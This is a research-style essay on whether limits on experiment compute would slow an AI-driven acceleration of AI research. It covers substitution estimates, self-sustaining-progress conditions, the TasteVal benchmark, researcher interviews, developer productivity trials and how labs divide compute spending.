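|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 0.71 | 1.8x | 4.9x | 5.7x |
| 0.83 | 1.9x | 10x | 32x |
| 0.91 | 1.95x | 18x | 1,024x |
| 1 | 2x | 32x | none |

At 4x labor, σ matters less than the weight on labor, which Greenblatt puts anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7.

Davidson thinks a ceiling below 10x is implausible and one below 30x somewhat implausible, which puts σ between about 0.83 and 1. He based this partly on asking AI researchers what a lab could do with unlimited thinking. Such a lab could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early, tune every piece of its software and come up with much better ideas. A washing-machine factory has few options like these, so estimates from manufacturing probably overstate the bottleneck in AI research.

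Those estimates also come from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas an explosion would multiply labor many thousandfold. They capture the effect of more workers but not of smarter ones. Eight AI researchers gave a median guess that a lab where everyone was as good as its best researcher would progress six times as fast as one where everyone was as good as the median researcher. Studies over longer periods tend to find a higher σ, perhaps because firms need time to reorganize around whichever input is plentiful. Fast automated researchers might reorganize a lab in days. A lab can also choose among several routes to better models, and it needs only one that doesn't depend on large amounts of compute.

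Davidson concludes that a compute bottleneck probably wouldn't matter much until labor had grown by several orders of magnitude. He puts the chance of an explosion despite the bottleneck at 10–40%, defining an explosion as a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute within a year on the same hardware. The bottleneck would take effect gradually, though. With σ at 0.83, a thousandfold increase in labor gives only a third of the pace that Cobb-Douglas does. The ceilings are also guesses about a lab unlike any that exists, and Davidson grants that a skeptic could accept a low one.

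### Eight orders of magnitude

In the comments on the note, one reader objected that even the skeptics' version of the formula doesn't fit the history of the field. In the 13 years after AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, the compute available for AI experiments grew by around eight orders of magnitude, or a hundred million times. Labor working on frontier AI grew by three or four, and by less after allowing for duplicated work. If compute and labor were strong complements, one of them should have stopped mattering long ago.

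If σ is 0.71 and labor and compute had equal weight in 2012, the formula implies that after compute grew 10^8-fold and labor grew 10^4-fold, 1% more compute would add only about 0.02% to the pace of progress. Labs would then have almost no reason to buy chips for experiments, yet they spend heavily on them.

Davidson accepted this as a strong objection to the simple formula and moved further toward a high σ. Another commenter pointed out that quantities alone can't show how substitutable two inputs are. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers over the same period, so labs should have shifted toward compute unless the two were perfect complements. Whitfill and Wu's regression therefore compares the change in the mix with the change in prices.

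Davidson also replied that the objection is much weaker if researchers need near-frontier experiments. Suppose a near-frontier experiment uses 1% as much compute as the lab's largest training run. A lab with twice the compute of that run can do 200 such experiments, and it can still do 200 if both its total compute and its largest run grow a hundredfold. Davidson guessed that the number had shrunk a little over the decade, because labs had scaled up their largest runs faster than their total compute. Labor, after allowing for duplication and the declining quality of new hires, had grown perhaps tenfold. With σ at 0.71, a tenfold increase in labor reduces the gain from 1% more labor to about 0.28%, down from 0.5%, so compute becomes more of a bottleneck but extra researchers still help. This version also explains why labs spend more and more on compute, since they have to do so to keep the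 number of near-frontier experiments from falling.

The reply weakens an argument in Davidson's own note. He had argued that near-frontier experiments can't be a serious bottleneck, because the number the world can run has fallen a lot in ten years and algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. But the number a single lab can run may have held steady. As a commenter calculated, 500 experiments at a thousandth of the size of the main run use half as much compute as that run, whether the main run costs $1 million or $100 million. Davidson's argument depends heavily on how the number has changed inside labs, and he wasn't confident about that.

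He thought the strongest evidence against the near-frontier version was a thought experiment about a lab with a much slower and weaker staff. That version implies that extra chips would be useless to such a lab, because it would have more experiments available than its people could code. But the lab could still use the chips to search automatically through thousands of model designs, or to run everything at larger scale.

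### When progress would sustain itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid choosing a formula for research at all. The group includes Whitfill and Wu, and it describes their results on substitution as inconclusive. It asks when better AI would be enough to keep accelerating AI progress with no growth in human labor or training compute. The condition is a product of three numbers:

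(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithms) > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency grows for each 1% of growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at about 1 because efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying effective compute by 2.7 raises a model's score by about 6.5 points, so the condition holds if each extra point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to meet the condition.

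The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. If AI made staff four times as productive over that stretch, as the poll at Anthropic suggested, each point multiplied productivity by 4^(1/16), a gain of about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also covers only labor, and applying Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 on labor reduces the gain to about 5% a point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to rise as models improve, so the condition could still hold later.

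Experiment compute enters the calculation in two places. The first is research effort, which combines human labor, AI labor and experiment compute, each weighted by its share of research spending. Part of the past growth in effort came from more chips, and the return to research already reflects that. The second is how strongly effort responds to capability. If labs need more experiments to make use of more capable models, that response weakens as projects wait for chips, and an acceleration that would have sustained itself becomes temporary. But better models also earn more money, which the lab can spend on chips.

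Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds a related model and finds a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations. Uncertainty about σ, which in this model is the substitutability between different research tasks, accounts for only 2% of the uncertainty in that result, against 45% for the rate at which AI gets cheaper to run. The model includes the compute a lab uses to run automated researchers but leaves out experiment compute, so the low figure for σ is no reason to worry less about experiment compute.

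### Testing whether better thinking saves compute

A more direct approach than studying what labs chose to buy is to give several researchers the same chips and compare how far each gets. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) did this in *TasteVal* with AI models and human experts on eight research tasks, such as training small language models and choosing their training data. They keep these tasks secret, but one example they didn't use is to pick 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, so that a fixed small model trained on them predicts good text as well as possible.

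The model under test described each experiment in words, and a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, coded it, ran it and reported the results. The 24 human experts used the same agent, so differences in coding ability did not affect the comparison. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours of compute on one H100 and 120 hours in total. Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much chip time a model and the best human on each task needed to reach the same score. They call the ratio a compute multiplier, but it measures savings in experiment compute, unlike the multipliers that labs quote for training methods.

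Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3x (95% interval 1.15x to 4.37x), meaning it needed less than half the best expert's chip time. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human. The ratio for the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of the final results, regardless of chip time, has doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. So the recent gains have come mostly from reaching good results with less chip time.

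This is good evidence that skilled choices can replace some experiment compute, at least on small problems. Jaffe and Sherburn also varied the amount of thinking while holding the model fixed, by giving Claude Opus 5.0 a setup that forced it to keep reasoning while experiments ran. With this setup, the model wrote down numerical predictions before seeing results, set conditions for stopping a run early and read more of the literature. It used chip time about 1.38 times as efficiently, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. Each attempt also cost 53% more in total. At Jaffe and Sherburn's price of $2.50 an hour for the chip, 38% more time on a 40-hour run costs $38, which is probably less than the extra thinking cost. The same thinking would save far more money if done before an experiment on thousands of chips.

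A researcher who can predict the result of an experiment doesn't have to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this on 1,173 past experiments, asking models to predict each score from a description and the earlier results in the same run. The best models have closed about half the gap between the error of a naive guess, such as repeating the last score, and the error that random variation makes unavoidable. If the current trend continues, they will close 90% of it by October 2030.

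The tasks are much easier to learn from than frontier research because each has a quick and reliable score. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, the ratio for the two models they tested fell by about half, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. Forty hours on an H100 is around 10^20 arithmetic operations, while frontier training runs in 2025 used 10^25 or more. The experiments therefore can't show whether good judgment replaces near-frontier experiments, which is where Whitfill and Wu's two versions differ. A 2x ratio means reaching the same score in half the time on one chip, and a lab running thousands of chips in parallel might not save the same fraction.

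The models also didn't come up with anything fundamentally new. A labeling model found no component that wasn't already in the literature in any of 540 final submissions or in about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The human experts' submissions contained none either. Most of the better submissions, by both people and models, combined known methods. TasteVal's steep trend may therefore be better evidence about refining known methods than about finding new ones.

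Jaffe and Sherburn nevertheless put their trend into Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining progress. The condition includes only the gain from better AI doing more work with the compute that runs automated researchers. Better judgment adds a second gain by getting more progress from each unit of experiment compute. Since December 2025 the TasteVal ratio has doubled for every 4.6 points on the ECI, a gain of about 15% per point, which is almost exactly the threshold. If AI directed every experiment and labs spent nothing on human researchers, progress would then sustain itself across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the value of more capable AI researchers. If a third of spending still went to people, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.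 These results assume that a trend from single-chip tasks holds on a frontier lab's clusters.

### The experiments nobody has run

In a November 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that existing data are too weak to settle the debate. In their rough calculation for frontier labs, algorithmic efficiency grew by about 1.1 a year in logarithmic terms, experiment compute by 1.3 and staff by 0.85. With two thirds of the weight on compute, research inputs grew by about 1.15 a year. Dividing efficiency growth by input growth gives a return of roughly 0.96. If compute stops growing, only labor's one-third weight counts, and the effective return drops to about 0.32, far below the 1 that an explosion would need. But the two-thirds weight and the Cobb-Douglas form are assumptions, and Ho and Whitfill want them tested.

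They propose giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets, studying how results change with scale, and measuring how much of the progress comes from better data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest also varying labor at random, and note that AI agents would be cheaper than people for this. It would cost even less for a lab to ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If they expected little from either alone but a lot from both together, that would suggest that researchers and compute are strong complements.

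Randomly assigning compute budgets wouldn't be enough to show which of Whitfill and Wu's two versions is closer to the truth. A lab would also have to vary the size of the model each method is meant to work in, for example by judging some teams on how well their method works in a model 100 times larger than any they have the compute to train. If extra labor made up for a small compute budget on the other teams but not on these, that would favor the near-frontier version.

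## What frontier researchers say limits them

Until someone runs those experiments, the most direct evidence is what researchers say slows them down. The earliest interviews date from 2024, before coding agents worked well, and are now mostly out of date.

*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports on hour-long interviews for Epoch AI with eight researchers and engineers, three of whom worked or had recently worked at large industry labs. All eight said engineering and debugging were time-consuming. Six stressed that planning and choosing hypotheses took little time but mattered enormously. Three mentioned compute, but as an obstacle to automation. They thought that if AI agents needed a lot of chips, labs might prefer to use those chips for experiments and bigger models.

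Two of the eight predicted that within five years agents would write code and run experiments from plain descriptions. Another called a 20–50% gain in their own productivity an extremely optimistic upper bound. Within about two years, coding agents at the frontier labs had come most of the way to the first prediction. But one participant's objection still applies. They argued that when researchers try something new, writing the code themselves shows them every decision they have to make, and they need that knowledge later when something goes wrong. If so, researchers who use agents spend some of the time they save on coding working out what the code does.

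### Nine hundred times the labor

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports on March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine 30 AI copies of every employee, each as skilled as the original but thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times the cognitive labor in total. In this scenario, compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the company would have enough extra chips to run the copies. The researchers estimated how much faster one of their own past projects would have gone and how long several years of normal AI progress would take.

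Most of the researchers interviewed named the time experiments take to run as the main limit. One said there was already a backlog of jobs, so extra labor wouldn't bring enormous speedups. The interviewers then asked about four ways better thinking might get more out of the same chips. The first three gains below apply to the experimental part of a project, and the last applies to the whole project.

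| Researcher | Overall progress | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible | Better allocation of chips and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5x over 3 years, 3x over 30 | 30% | 15% | 5% | 20% |
| 2 | about 3.3x over 5 years | 1.5x–2x | less than fixing bugs | more than fixing bugs | about the same as fixing bugs |
| 3 | 20x over 60 years | 2x–5x | 2x–4x | 10x | 10x–100x |
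| 4 | 10x over 3 years, about 3x over 10 | 2x–5x | 2x–5x | "massively speeds things up" | "Doesn't matter very much" |
| 5 | 3x over 3 years, 5x–10x over 10 | 5% | 10–15% | 15–20% | 5% |

The researchers disagreed widely about the gains for smaller experiments, with estimates from 5% to 10x. The gains depend on whether small results carry over to large models. One researcher noted that training on human feedback may do nothing for GPT-2 even though it works on GPT-3. Where small tests are informative, faster coding helps a lot, because the researchers said coding time is the main limit on small experiments. Large experiments gain less, since labs usually find the bugs at small scale first.

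They also disagreed about how much the choice of experiments could improve. One said that skilled people already choose well and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone can do. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so choosing better might find more of them. Jaffe and Sherburn later found that Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the chip time of the best human expert, which favors the second view, at least on small problems.

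The researchers' answers on overall progress imply a tighter compute limit than Greenblatt's formula does. Their median estimate is a speedup of about 3.3x, counting each researcher once and using the ten-year answer where there is one. If algorithms account for two thirds of progress, algorithmic progress would be about 4.5 times as fast. Greenblatt's labor exponent of 0.55 gives 42x for 900 times the labor, and 6.5x even if only the copies' speed counts, not their number. Davidson's equal-weight CES formula gives 4.5x only if σ is about 0.7, which Davidson thought too low for AI research.

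The five researchers were guessing about a situation nobody has experienced, and they stressed how uncertain they were. The formulas also ignore that good ideas would get harder to find over the years their answers cover, so the true σ may be higher. The interviewers found all five through their own professional contacts. One researcher was glad that others had named compute as a bottleneck, because a "software-only singularity just sounds terrifying", so hope may have influenced some answers.

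### Short of compute, engineers or ideas

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 people and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier labs, and four others had done so before. They were asked what might hold back AI that automates research, which is a slightly different question from what slows a lab today. Compute came up in 11 interviews and data in five. Some of the 11 saw compute as an engineering problem that scaling would solve, and others saw it as a physical barrier to explosive growth.

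One frontier lab researcher called human time "a very key constraint on progress", and expected this to change once models could reliably judge their own work. Fifteen participants distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought AI could easily produce ideas but would have trouble telling good ones from bad.

Public statements from the labs are similarly mixed. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, appeared on the Core Memory podcast in December 2025. He ranks about 300 internal projects and helps decide which get compute, according to the summary of *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). Metacast's episode notes, *OpenAI's Research Chief On The Soup Wars, Poker And The Next Models*, describe employees "begging him for more, more, more GPUs". The competition for chips among these projects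 shows that OpenAI has plenty of ideas to test, though few of them may be good.

In February 2026, Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a lab has to order its chips a year or two ahead, and that if customers then want more than it expected, "research gets squeezed". Four months later, in the Bloomberg interview *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he said that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth a year but that revenue had more than tripled in a single quarter. By his February reasoning, this should have left less compute for research. He also said that a company with enough demand can get more chips within a month or two, so he seems to see such shortages as short-lived.

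In the same February interview, he argued that chips have diminishing returns. He gave an example, with numbers he stressed were made up, of a lab that raises research from 50% to 70% of a $100 billion compute budget. The lab would have 1.4 times the research compute, but model quality grows only with the logarithm of compute, so the extra $20 billion would improve the model little. He said it might be better to spend the money on serving customers or hiring better engineers.

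In late 2024, the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, asked four frontier researchers how much AI assistance multiplied their company's algorithmic progress, and reported answers of about 1.1x to 1.2x. The answers they later listed, including one from a former frontier researcher, ranged from 1.05x–1.1x to 2x. The forecasters said at least two respondents seemed to confuse faster labor with faster progress, which would make the survey an overestimate.

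Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that coding models gave "maybe, I don't know, a 15-20% total factor speed up", up from about 5% six months earlier. In June he told Bloomberg that the speedup was 20–30%, up from 10–15% a year before. The two accounts are inconsistent, since the gain was 10–15% in mid-2025 according to the June one but 5% a couple of months later according to the February one. He was guessing both times, but both estimates are far below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported for their own output.

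### Why the accounts conflict

Researchers may report different limits because they do different jobs. In Owen's interviews, those who worked on small experiments barely mentioned running them as a separate task, while those on large training runs described it as a serious challenge. One kept a spreadsheet of training jobs by hand. A pre-training team has to show that a method works at large scale, so each test takes many chips. An infrastructure team can check much of its work in short runs and spends most of its time on code. One of Forethought's interviewees said that fine-tuning, a form of post-training, is limited more by talent than by compute. Forethought also heard that reinforcement learning tends to have more bugs than other work. A post-training researcher could therefore get much more out of a coding agent than a colleague in pre-training, and their differing accounts could both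 be accurate.

The main limit also changes when coding gets faster. A researcher who spent four days coding and one day waiting for chips in 2024 would have named engineering as the main limit. If an agent now does the coding in half a day, the one-day wait is the largest part of the job, even if the lab has no fewer chips than before. Amodei made the general point by citing Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the gain from speeding up the rest. Researchers may therefore complain more about compute because coding tools have made coding faster.

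A researcher's wait for chips also doesn't show what limits the lab. An anonymous reader of the newsletter ChinaTalk wrote in 2025 that each research team has a fixed compute budget and always queues enough experiments to keep its chips close to fully busy. If so, there will be a queue however many chips the lab buys, even on a team that has run out of good ideas and is queuing worse experiments. A new researcher's idea helps if it is better than the worst experiment it replaces, so the reader was too strict in concluding that she speeds up progress only if her ideas are better than her colleagues' average. But the reader's account does explain why a lab can be short of compute and ideas at once.

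A lab that spends its money well buys chips and hires engineers until another million dollars spent on either would yield roughly the same progress. Even then, its researchers would still complain about waiting for compute, and its managers would still want to hire. These complaints show that both compute and engineers are valuable, but not how well one can replace the other.

### Feeling faster and being faster

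All of this evidence relies on people judging their own work, and they can get even the direction of an effect wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial at METR with 16 developers and 246 tasks on mature projects, which the developers had known for five years on average. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected beforehand that AI would cut the time a task took by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20%, but it had actually made tasks take 19% longer.

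Patel asked Amodei about this result, and Amodei said the gains inside Anthropic were "really unambiguous" and that the company sees them every few months when it launches a model. But launches also reflect more chips and staff, so the effect of coding tools can't be isolated from launches alone. Patel also asked why the lab with the best coding model hadn't pulled ahead, since the leading labs kept overtaking each other. Amodei replied that a 5% speedup had been too small to notice and that the advantage was only starting to grow.

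The 19% slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools and shouldn't be applied to current ones. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blog post, reanalyzed the data and estimated a 6% speedup overall, 12% on tasks developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most.

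METR thinks these figures are probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, although a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put some off too. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Others ran several agents at once, so they couldn't easily say how long any one task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest "material acceleration", but that this kind of trial is now unreliable. So the 2025 measurements show that people misjudge their own speed, but not how much faster a lab's engineers are today.

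Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, 71 of them researchers, and asked separately about the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported a 3x gain in speed but only a 1.4x to 2x gain in value, depending on the wording. METR expected this gap, for the same reason that Greenblatt discounts answers about current tasks. It suspects that respondents to Anthropic's staff surveys report gains in speed rather than value. Even the value figures may be too high. Seven respondents reported gains of 10x or more on at least two value questions. METR could check public work from two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains. METR's own employees, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the lowest gains of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the respondents weren't a random sample.

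If the survey's value figures measured serial labor acceleration, Greenblatt's formula would imply that overall progress is about 1.14 to 1.31 times as fast, with experiment compute held fixed. Amodei's estimates of 15–30% fall in the same range. The agreement only weakly supports either set of estimates, because most of the survey's respondents don't work at frontier labs and Amodei didn't explain how he got his numbers.

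## How labs divide compute between experiments and final training runs

How a lab spends its compute is another clue to what limits it, and this clue doesn't depend on researchers judging their own speed. The best-known figures are Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute that year, including about $5 billion on research and development and $1.8 billion on serving users. The final training runs of the models it released cost about $500 million, or about a tenth of R&D compute spending.

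### How Epoch AI got to a tenth

The totals come from documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024 and that journalists later saw. They listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for running models for users, and $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts research spending in 2024 at $2 billion, and added this to training because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates the two. If OpenAI was spreading the cost over one year or three, the R&D total would be $4 billion or $6 billion, and the final runs would make up about 12% or 8% of it.

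To estimate the cost of the final runs, Epoch AI looked at the models that OpenAI released or announced up to March 2025, since a lab pays for training some months before a release. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it multiplied its guesses for the number of chips (40,000 to 100,000 H100s), the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the rental price ($1.50 to $3 per chip-hour). The middle of each range gives about $390 million. The low ends give $130 million and the high ends $1.2 billion, which is less than a quarter of the R&D compute. For the other models, Epoch AI estimated the number of arithmetic operations and converted it into dollars. These estimates are less certain, and for the video model Sora Turbo the top of the range is 100 times the bottom.

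The spending totals are also uncertain, because the documents' figures for the last quarter of 2024 were projections. The totals fit what is known about OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion and its large losses. The $1.8 billion probably leaves out what Microsoft paid to run OpenAI's models in its own products. Still, the final runs would reach even a third of R&D compute only if nearly every guess were wrong in the same direction.

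### What the other nine tenths paid for

Epoch AI calculated the cost of experiments by subtraction, so "experiments" here means all R&D compute except the final runs of released models. Some of this compute goes to ablations, in which researchers remove or replace one component of a model to see its effect, as Gundlach and colleagues did with their small Transformers. An ablation that uses eight chips for a day costs about $400 at $2 per chip-hour.

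Scaling tests train the same design at several sizes to find out whether a gain grows or fades. Anthropic has a team for this called Science of Scaling. According to Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* (2026), the team tries to reduce uncertainty before the company commits compute to a large project. Labs also prepare for the final run with trial runs, called derisking runs, which can catch problems like the instability that Moonshot had to fix in Muon. A trial with a tenth of GPT-4.5's compute would cost about $39 million, roughly as much as 100,000 of the $400 ablations.

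The remainder also includes compute used to train large models that a lab never releases, generate synthetic training data, and run jobs that fail. Some of it isn't experimental. For example, if OpenAI trained a model in 2024 and released it after March 2025, Epoch AI's method counts the model's final training run among the experiments.

The value of faster coding depends heavily on the mix of small and large experiments. OpenAI's remaining $4.5 billion would pay for about 11 million of the small ablations or about 115 of the large trials. A lab that mostly ran ablations would need a lot of code, so coding agents could help it enormously. If it mostly ran large trials, it would need less code per dollar of compute, and its researchers would spend more of their time deciding what to include. Cunningham and colleagues note that outsiders don't know how labs divide their experiment compute.

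### Where the split stands now

No public estimate for 2025 or 2026 is as complete as the one for OpenAI in 2024, but several companies have disclosed partial information.

| Company | Period | R&D compute | Compute for serving customers | Final runs as a share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Oct 2024 to Sept 2025 | $141 million | no estimate | 22.6% |
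| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | no estimate | 12.3% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | no estimate |
| Anthropic | first half of 2026 | most of $8.9 billion | under a third of $8.9 billion | no estimate |

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives the figures for the two Chinese companies. MiniMax and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, disclosed their R&D compute when they went public in January 2026, and Denain and Wu estimated the cost of their final runs from their published models. MiniMax's 22.6% depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without MiniMax's video models, the share falls to about 12%, which is too low because the R&D total still includes experiments for those models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a similar ratio for OLMo 3, a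 family of open models.

The evidence is mixed on whether companies behind the frontier spend less on experiments because they can copy what the leaders have found to work. MiniMax's higher share for final training runs fits this idea, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. In a later essay, Epoch AI cites the two companies' large spending on experiments as evidence that copying doesn't remove the cost of finding out what works. DeepSeek's expensive test of fill-in-the-middle, a method that was already public, is further evidence of this.

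These are shares of spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because jobs fail and researchers stop to debug them. If experiments did half as much arithmetic per chip-hour as final runs, a final run that took 10% of spending would do about 18% of the arithmetic.

For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI relied on year-end projections reported by The Information. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) summarizes the 2026 figures from the company's filing to go public. These figures don't separate final runs from experiments, but a rough check is possible. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites Anthropic's chief science officer as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Under Denain and Wu's assumptions about chips and prices, a pre-training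 run of 10^26 operations costs around $260 million, with a range of $120 million to $560 million. Five such runs would cost about $1.3 billion, compared with more than $4.5 billion of R&D compute in half a year. Anthropic therefore probably still spends most of its R&D compute on something other than final runs. However, the largest Claude models may have taken more compute, and reinforcement learning costs more per operation because it uses chips less efficiently.

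The share of OpenAI's R&D compute used for final training runs may have fallen in 2025. Epoch AI reports that the company's spending on R&D compute was projected to grow from about $5 billion to about $9 billion that year, while GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. These estimates don't cover Google DeepMind.

The new figures are also relevant to Whitfill and Wu's assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute. That assumption is harmless only if the true ratio is steady. At OpenAI in 2024, everything outside the final runs cost about nine times as much as those runs. If the ratio rose in 2025, it may well have changed in earlier years too.

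### When code is ready before the chips are

A hypothetical lab has 100 units of compute a month. It uses 30 to serve customers, 10 for final training runs and 60 for experiments, roughly OpenAI's proportions in 2024. Each idea takes one unit to test, and the researchers used to code 60 ideas a month, just enough to use all the experiment compute. With coding agents, they can now code 120.

The lab can run 60 tests a month on the most promising ideas and queue the rest, or it can test all 120 with half a unit of compute each. The second option works for ideas whose effects are obvious in small models. But if the lab saves compute by halving the number of repeat runs, the random error in each comparison grows by about 40%, and small gains become harder to see.

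The lab could instead take compute from the final training run. Halving that run frees 5 units and allows 65 tests. The released model then gets half the training compute, so to make up the difference, the five extra tests would have to find methods that together double training efficiency, such as about four that each improve it 1.2x. The lab may accept one weaker model, since it can reuse the methods in later ones.

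Halving the compute for customers frees 15 units and allows 75 tests, but it sacrifices a lot of revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Since less than a third of the $8.9 billion compute and infrastructure bill went to serving customers, each dollar spent on serving them brought in more than $5 on average. A lab would cut its least profitable users first, so the first few units would lose it less revenue than the average. But even if it stopped serving customers and training new models, it would have only 100 units for its 120 ideas.

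Coding agents also need chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, though they think AI labor is still a small part of research spending. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research took about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute in one week of July. It isn't clear whether that includes the experiments agents launched or only the agents themselves. If agents took 6 of the 60 experiment units in the example, the lab could run only 54 tests. In Greenblatt's formula, a 10% cut in experiment compute cancels a 9% gain in research labor, so the agents are worth running if they speed up the staff by more than 9%.

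Frontier labs keep adding compute. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's compute bill at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If compute grew as fast as that spending, fourfold a year, it would double every six months, and the lab in the example could test all 120 ideas within half a year without changing its split. It would take longer if tests had to grow along with the final runs. A single jump in coding speed would therefore cause only a temporary shortage of compute, but the shortage could persist if coding kept getting faster.

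### Reading a bottleneck from a budget

A sensible lab moves compute between experiments, final training and serving until an extra unit is worth about the same in each, so more chips would help all three. If a lab spends nine times as much on experiments as on the final run, that shows it can run a great many experiments before further ones stop being worth the money. It doesn't show that compute is what limits algorithmic progress, or that experiment compute is scarcer than anything else.

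According to Cunningham and colleagues, if a lab minimizes its costs, the share of its research budget that goes to an input equals the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more of that input. If the lab doesn't minimize costs perfectly, the share still reflects what it believes the gain to be. But the rule covers only a small change in one input, so two labs with identical budgets today could gain very different amounts of research effort from a large increase in labor if their elasticities of substitution (σ) differed. Applying the rule also requires knowing what the lab pays its researchers, which the compute split leaves out.

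It would be more informative to know how the split changes as coding gets faster. In Greenblatt's formula, the value of an extra chip depends only on the ratio of labor to experiment compute. When labor becomes twice as effective, an extra chip becomes worth about 46% more, and it returns to its old value only once the lab has doubled its experiment compute. This quantifies the incentive Tadepalli describes for labs to buy more chips.

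The available figures don't show a consistent shift in R&D's share of compute spending. At Anthropic, R&D took about 60% in 2025, and its share seems to have risen in the first half of 2026, as the share for customers fell from about 40% to under a third. At OpenAI, R&D's share probably fell, from almost three quarters in 2024 to a little over half in 2025. The 2025 estimate relies on Epoch AI's statement that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which implies about $17 billion in 2025. These numbers come from projections, press reports and a securities filing that may define R&D differently, and most of the OpenAI change came before coding agents were writing much of the labs' code. Customer demand could explain both shifts.

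Experiment compute may nonetheless be unusually scarce at the moment. According to Amodei, labs order most of their chips a year or two ahead, so many of the chips they used in 2026 were ordered when their researchers still wrote much of the code themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) proposes that labs regularly publish how they allocate compute. If they reported experiments and final runs separately, outsiders could see whether the experiment share rises each time coding tools improve.

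## What labs pay for researchers compared with compute

A lab's research budget also pays for people. If labs minimize their costs, Cunningham and colleagues' rule implies that comparing payroll with compute spending should reveal the exponents that Greenblatt had to guess.

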